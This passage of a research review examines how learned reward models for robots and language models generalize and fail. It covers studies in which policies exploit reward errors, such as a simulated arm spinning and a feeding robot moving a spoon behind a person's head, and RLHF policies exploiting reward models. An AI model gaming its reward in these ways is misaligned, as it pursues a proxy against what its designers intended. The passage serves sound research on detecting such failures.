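RAPL's policies succeeded about as often as policies trained on the true reward. In the simple world, their success rates were about 80% for avoiding the area and 60% for pushing objects together. With the arm, the rate was about 70%, while no baseline got much above 10%. With only 25 rankings, the success rate was still about 45%.

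To test whether the reward transfers to a different robot, Tian and colleagues trained it on videos of a Franka arm and used it to train a policy for a Kuka arm, keeping the objects and the preference the same. RAPL again succeeded about as often as the true reward, while the baselines rarely succeeded. In the simple world, a reward learned from a short stick worked for a gripper and for a longer stick. The longer stick was better at keeping objects together and succeeded about 80% of the time, so the reward did not just make it copy the short stick's performance.

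This table gives the average rank correlation between learned and true rewards over the course of a video. The cluttered scene adds objects whose colour doesn't matter, but the researchers trained and tested the reward in the same setting.

| Reward | Franka | Franka, cluttered scene | Kuka, not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Network that predicts the reward directly from images | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
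| Optimal transport with original ImageNet features | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Optimal transport with R3M features, trained on everyday video | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Comparing RAPL with the ImageNet row isolates the effect of the feedback fairly well, because both use the same kind of network, the same reward formula and ten expert videos. The comparison with direct prediction isolates it less well, because that network's reward didn't use the expert videos, although the network learned from the same 150 rankings. No baseline used that network's features in the optimal-transport reward, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better features from that of the expert videos. The network's heat maps also highlighted the robot arm and the background, a possible sign of causal confusion, or reliance on spurious correlates.

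### Cups, forks and bags of chips

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real Franka arm with real human feedback. The arm had to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by its edges, and take a fork by its handle and place it gently in a bowl. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task could often complete the task but used the wrong grip.

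For each task, the researchers collected 20 human rankings and trained RAPL on them. The resulting reward then produced 200 artificial rankings of the policy's own movements. With direct preference optimization, a method that trains a policy on rankings without a separate reinforcement-learning step, they adjusted the policy to favour the higher-ranked movements. A user then judged one movement in each of 15 random arrangements as good or bad. These are the shares judged good:

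| Rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 100 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Direct prediction, from 20 human rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Direct prediction, from 60 human rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Optimal transport with features for task progress | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

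With the same 20 rankings, RAPL's average was 0.40 higher than direct prediction's. If the 45 trials for each method are independent, this difference is about four standard errors. RAPL's lead of 0.17 over direct prediction with 60 rankings is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. These estimates leave out variation between training runs. Tian and colleagues don't report how many people gave the rankings or judged the results.

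The arrangements of the objects varied, but the robot, the tasks and the preferences stayed the same, so a change of robot body was tested only in simulation. Direct preference optimization also tests the reward less severely than full policy training would. The reward only had to rank movements that the original policy already produced, so the policy had little opportunity to find movements that exploited the reward's errors.

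### Human-like structure or the preference itself?

RAPL treats videos as similar when their rewards are similar, so its success doesn't show that human-like similarity in general helps. Two videos might look almost identical except that the robot briefly enters the forbidden area in one. A person judging general similarity would probably pair them, while RAPL's training should separate them. The encoder may also discard information that doesn't affect the preference, just as the model in the four-action example kept only harm.

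One could test this by using features trained on one preference to learn a different one. Tian and colleagues showed that RAPL can learn a reward for task progress alone, but they retrained the encoder with 150 new rankings. RAPL is therefore best seen as an efficient way to learn one particular preference, which may be all a designer needs.

SIRL provides better evidence for reusable structure, because its similarity questions don't specify a preference and the researchers then tested many rewards. In simulation, however, the simulated person judged similarity using exactly the four features that made up every test reward. Wynn and colleagues' simulation has a similar limitation. SIRL therefore shows that an encoder trained to keep all the relevant features makes later rewards easier to learn, but not that ordinary similarity judgments contain those features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge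 that they almost "engineered" their participants' representations by explaining what mattered.

### Feature quality and success

The FERL and SIRL experiments measure feature quality separately from reward accuracy. FERL calculates the error of each learned feature, and SIRL uses a linear probe to predict all the true features at once. The SIRL measure is close to the translation term in Bobu and colleagues' formal account of human and robot representations. In both cases, the experimenters chose the true features themselves and did not measure how the participants would represent the movements without instructions.

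In SIRL's simulations, the method with the best features also learned the best rewards. But the FERL user study suggests that feature scores alone can be misleading about reward quality. The users' features did not differ significantly from the experts' in accuracy (p = 0.096), but only the experts' features gave a clear advantage when the robot had to build the whole reward from them.

The RAPL papers have no comparable measure of the features. They report the correlation between learned and true rewards, which is hard to interpret. RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.47 on the Kuka and trained a successful policy. The reward from direct prediction had a correlation of 0.38 on the Franka, not much lower, but its policy almost always failed.

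## Which measurements predict how a learned reward will fail on new inputs?

No single measurement predicts every way a learned reward can fail. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept back from training that the reward ranks correctly. Rewards that score above 90% on this check can still produce policies that almost never succeed. Measurements of a reward model's internal features might predict failures better, but no study seems to have tested them properly against held-out accuracy.

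### Four failures

A reward that works on its training data can fail on new inputs for at least four reasons. The coffee robot can illustrate them all:

| Failure | Example | Measurement that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | No feature tracks the distance from the laptop | A probe for distance, compared with a probe that gets only surface information |
| Unused attribute | The features contain the distance, but the reward head ignores it | Changing only the distance and checking whether the reward changes |
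| Spurious correlate | The reward depends on the distance, but also on the mug being on the left | Comparisons in which the laptop is on the left |
| Breakdown under optimization | The penalty for closeness is right at every distance in the data but disappears at shorter ones | Training a policy and judging its movements by the true standard |

A probe would not detect a problem in the last three cases. Changing the distance would show that the reward doesn't depend on it, but not that the reward depends on the side of the table. Training a policy can expose all four failures, but it takes a lot of compute and doesn't show which one occurred. A general similarity score is a poor test even for a missing attribute, since the model that left out harm in the four-action example scored 0.995.

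*GIFT* (2026), a paper on robot rewards, makes a coarser division between misspecified rewards and rewards whose values on new inputs are unreliable no matter how the designer parameterizes them.

### High accuracy and poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied such failures in simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers could use to label comparisons automatically and to judge the finished policies.

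They produced movements of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. They then fitted a small neural network to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a policy on the network's reward for a million steps. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Task | Training comparisons | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
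|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

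Within each task, success rises with accuracy, but an accuracy of about 96% corresponds to 5% success in one task and 44% in another. In Reacher, the policy from the most accurate reward had the lowest average true reward, −42.7, compared with −11.9 for the medium dataset.

More data helped so little partly because the added data was similar to what was already there. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but they come from only eight times as many movements (324 instead of 40), and the same mixture of expert and random actions produced all of the movements.

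A policy can also perform poorly because policy training failed. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In Reacher, with the largest dataset, the learned reward gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so policy training had optimized the learned reward and the reward itself was wrong. In an additional running task, also with the largest dataset, the learned reward scored the better policy higher, so they attributed the failure to policy training.

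### What went wrong in each task

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. Eight of the reward model's 13 inputs were distractors, which had no effect on the true reward. One distractor, joint speed, was slightly positively correlated with reward in the training data, and the network gave it a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.05, a joint speed of 2 would add 0.1 to the learned reward, but a speed of 100 would add 5. A spurious correlate can therefore have almost no influence on the training comparisons but dominate the learned reward once a policy exploits it.

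Removing all the distractors greatly improved the Reacher policy, and its performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added more of them back. Removing them also slightly raised held-out accuracy, so accuracy did give a small sign that the distractors were harmful.

Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error was in how the reward used a relevant input. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two measures are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, which covers nearly all the data. Beyond that point, the learned reward keeps rising, so a robot optimizing it moves the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

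A missing attribute had a larger effect. When the researchers hid information about the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing this information, so it was necessary for the reward model but not for the policy.

In Itch Scratching, the inputs contained everything the true reward uses, but the reward model did not learn to combine them into "the robot has made a scratching motion." More data, a larger network, error-free preferences and the removal of distractors did not solve this. Performance rose dramatically when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched. This is good evidence that a human-named attribute can help a reward generalize, although the model was given the attribute here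 and did not have to learn it. A probe for scratching might have revealed the problem before any policy training, but the researchers used other diagnostics.

Errors in the preference labels widened the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained on it. One simulated person, who chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons. Reward models trained on these labels matched or exceeded the held-out accuracy of those trained on perfect labels but produced much worse policies. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

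Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to explain these failures. A saliency map gives the slope of the reward with respect to each input at each moment of a movement. In Feeding, the slope for the spoon's position should have changed sign at the mouth, but it didn't. The researchers made this diagnosis after the policy had failed, and they had to know the correct slope to make it. They also tried penalizing the policy for leaving the training data, but the policy exploited the penalty too and performed even worse.

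### Rewards that people can read

Such errors are easier to recognize when people can read the reward. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned rewards as decision trees. Each branch tests one variable against a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 1.16, and each endpoint gives a fixed reward per time step. The method uses comparisons between movements to estimate each one's total value, spreads that value evenly over its time steps, and chooses the splits that best fit the result.

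Sixty-two people compared movements in four simulated tasks. The learned rewards for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole trained good policies, but the other two relied on spurious correlations. In FoodLava, a maze with food at the end, the tree gave a high reward to the entire top third. Most of the recorded movements that got that far had gone on to the food, so spreading value evenly could not reveal that reaching the food was what mattered. The policy solved most of the maze but earned no extra reward for continuing to the food.

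In RoboCar, a car must drive to a goal in a random position, but always starts facing right. Most of the successful recordings had the goal to the right, so the car drove straight ahead. The tree correctly gave its highest reward for reaching the goal, but also penalized leaving a narrow horizontal corridor. Some policies drove straight ahead even when the goal was behind the car. Bewley and Lecue could trace this to particular branches of the tree, much as Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong player was ignoring the ball.

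When labels for the same recordings were computed from the true reward, the RoboCar policy did as well as one trained on that reward, and the FoodLava policy did only slightly worse. The recordings therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the human judgments, or the algorithm's choice of pairs to be judged, must have contributed.

A readable reward can also fail when a policy is optimized against it. In a separate experiment, one person judged movements while the policy was learning. When the judgments stopped after 100 episodes, the spacecraft's reward favoured low altitude regardless of speed, and the policy learned to crash. Spreading the same number of judgments over more of the training produced a reward for slow descent and soft landings. The later judgments covered behaviour that the policy had just discovered, and Tien and colleagues' extra comparisons lacked this coverage.

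### Distance from the true reward

When the true reward is known, an experimenter can compare it with the learned one directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that judging a reward by the policy it produces can be misleading. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy will choose A and look perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy will choose C, the user's worst outcome.

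Their distance, EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), ignores differences that never change which policy is best. One such difference is potential shaping, a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states and γ is the discount factor. Along a long path these bonuses cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting point. To remove them, EPIC replaces each reward with

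C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where a is the action and the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. For a chatbot that gets one reward per response, this amounts to little more than subtracting each prompt's average reward. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

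D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Two equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

The choice of coverage distribution can reverse the result. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC distances from the true reward on the states in the reward's training data and on the states that arose during policy training:

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance during policy training |
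|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Noisy preferences | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Perfect preferences | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Information about food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Information about food visible | 0.165 | 0.309 |

The effect of hiding the food is obvious even on the training data, where an EPIC distance of 0.684 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06. In the other two comparisons, the reward model that looks better on the training data is worse on the states the policy visits. EPIC can therefore detect a missing attribute in advance, but it may rank reward models in the wrong order when their failures appear only outside the training data.

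Gleave and colleagues found in experiments that EPIC distance predicted the success of policy training. They also proved an upper limit on regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward. The limit is 16K·‖R‖₂·D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is at least 1. K must be large if an optimized policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. Regret can never exceed 2‖R‖₂/(1 − γ), so the limit is informative only when K·D is below 1/8. Even when K is 1, this requires a correlation above about 0.97. Every distance in the table is too large to meet this condition, although the tasks there are continuous and need a different version of the proof.

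*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's random pairs of states also force the learned reward to score transitions unlike any in its training data, which makes its values inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. These distances put both a lower and an upper limit on worst-case regret, so a large distance implies that some policy choice would go badly wrong. The paper also proves that no distance of EPIC's type can guarantee an upper limit on regret relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. This is compatible with Gleave and colleagues' proof, because their limit grows with the size of the whole reward function, including rewards for transitions that never occur.

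According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards with a STARC distance near 0 rank policies in almost the same order, and two with a distance near 1 rank them in almost the opposite order. The paper gives 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards, although half the Euclidean distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is 0.71.

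All these distances need the true reward, or a trusted substitute, so they suit simulations better than chatbots. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses EPIC to test rewards for task progress. Its method, which describes each situation as a list of objects and their attributes, had an average EPIC distance of 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best method without such descriptions. It also generalized better than supervised reward models trained on a single domain, which, according to the paper, tend to overfit surface patterns.

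### Benchmark accuracy and reward variance

Designers of language-model rewards usually rely on benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on one benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict best-of-N results. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

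Benchmark scores are less useful for policy training. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted weak results. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, averaging about 60 on the tests, if the reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and had trained on similar prompts.

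This experiment would probably miss a breakdown under optimization, because the researchers reported each policy's best intermediate version. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look like a success.

Accuracy falls short partly because it ignores the size of the differences between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies among the policy's own responses to a prompt. If a reward model gives nearly all likely responses rewards between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy will hardly learn, even if the model ranks those responses perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises that limit tenfold.

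For a linear reward head with weights w, the reward variance is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features over the policy's responses. Even if an attribute has a sound weight, the policy may learn little from it when the responses hardly differ in that attribute. The same reward model can therefore work well for one policy but not another, as Razin and colleagues confirmed with four public reward models.

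In their main experiment, ArmoRM served as the true reward and a small language model as the policy. They measured each reward model's properties beforehand and correlated them with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
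| Accuracy on responses from the original dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative rank correlations for accuracy come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate with low variance, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Variance predicts how fast a policy will change, but not whether the change will be good. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training on it raised its own reward the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

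Researchers have since tried to improve the accuracy measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights ranking errors by how much they would harm policy training, since some errors are harmless or useful. The weighted scores usually correlate with the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with policy training, compared with at most 0.14 for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. These figures are consistent with a sample of six reward models. If that was the sample size, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

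### How to test a predictor properly

A convincing test of an internal measurement would compare many reward models trained on the same preferences:

1. Choose preferences for which the intended attribute and a known correlate usually agree. Train about 100 reward models on them, with different encoders, random starting points and training settings.
2. Record each model's held-out accuracy and internal scores, such as human similarity, probe accuracy for the intended attribute, and the change in reward when only that attribute changes. Fix the choice of layer and formula at this stage.
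3. Measure ranking accuracy on several kinds of shifted comparisons, including some where the correlate points to the wrong answer.
4. Train several policies against each reward model from the same starting point, and judge them by the true standard.
5. Predict the results for reward models left out of the analysis, once from held-out accuracy alone and once with an internal score added.

The last step matters because a score can correlate with policy quality merely by tracking accuracy. Suppose an internal score has a correlation of 0.5 with policy quality and 0.7 with held-out accuracy, which itself has a correlation of 0.6 with policy quality. The partial correlation, which removes what accuracy already explains, is

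(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.14

so the score adds very little. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% reliability takes about 85 reward models. Repeated policy runs against the same reward model don't add to that number, a problem that affected the p-values of Wynn and colleagues. Encoders from one family tend to behave alike, so the experimenter should also leave out whole families when testing the predictions.

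The reward models also have to differ in how they fail. If all 100 lead to near-zero success, as the Itch Scratching rewards in the table did, there are no differences for a measurement to predict.

Step 4 needs a check that the learned reward caused the bad policy. Scoring a known good policy with that reward helps, as it did in the running task. But a policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so a policy may learn to run right instead of getting the coin. Moving the coin would then reveal an error in the policy, not in the reward.

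### Internal features and failures in recent studies

No 2026 study found so far runs this whole test, though several cover parts of it. Nadaf's library includes many of the internal measurements, but he validated it on only two reward models, too few to relate a measurement to failures across models.

*HARVE* (2026) comes closest to linking features with failures. It tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness, covering 13 kinds of exploit. It uses some of these pairs to find feature directions associated with the exploits, then removes the reward direction's component along them. For example, if the reward direction is (2, 1) and the exploit direction is (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 2, and subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), so moving a response's features along the exploit direction no longer changes the reward.

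The edit made the reward models more robust to the exploits while preserving their general performance, and it worked better than further training. The exploit directions therefore contribute to the failures. But the method needs examples of an exploit before it can find the direction, so it doesn't predict unknown weaknesses. An experimenter could check whether the size of the removed part predicts which reward models fail most, but eight models would be too few for a reliable answer.

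A reward model's features can also help detect reward exploitation while a policy is training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to compress its features, keeping mainly the information that helps predict preferences. Responses that exploited the reward consistently appeared as outliers in this compressed space. A developer could stop training early when such outliers appear, but by then the policy has already begun to exploit the reward.

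Success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a representation to separate successful from failed attempts by language-model agents. On attempts by a model left out of training, it scored 0.795 on average (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect separation) after training on one other model and 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for models seen in training. On benchmarks left out of training, it did no better than an untrained encoder, however many benchmarks it had trained on. Similarly, a reward measurement that predicts failures with a new policy might not predict them on a new kind of task, so the shifted comparisons in step 3 need to include both.
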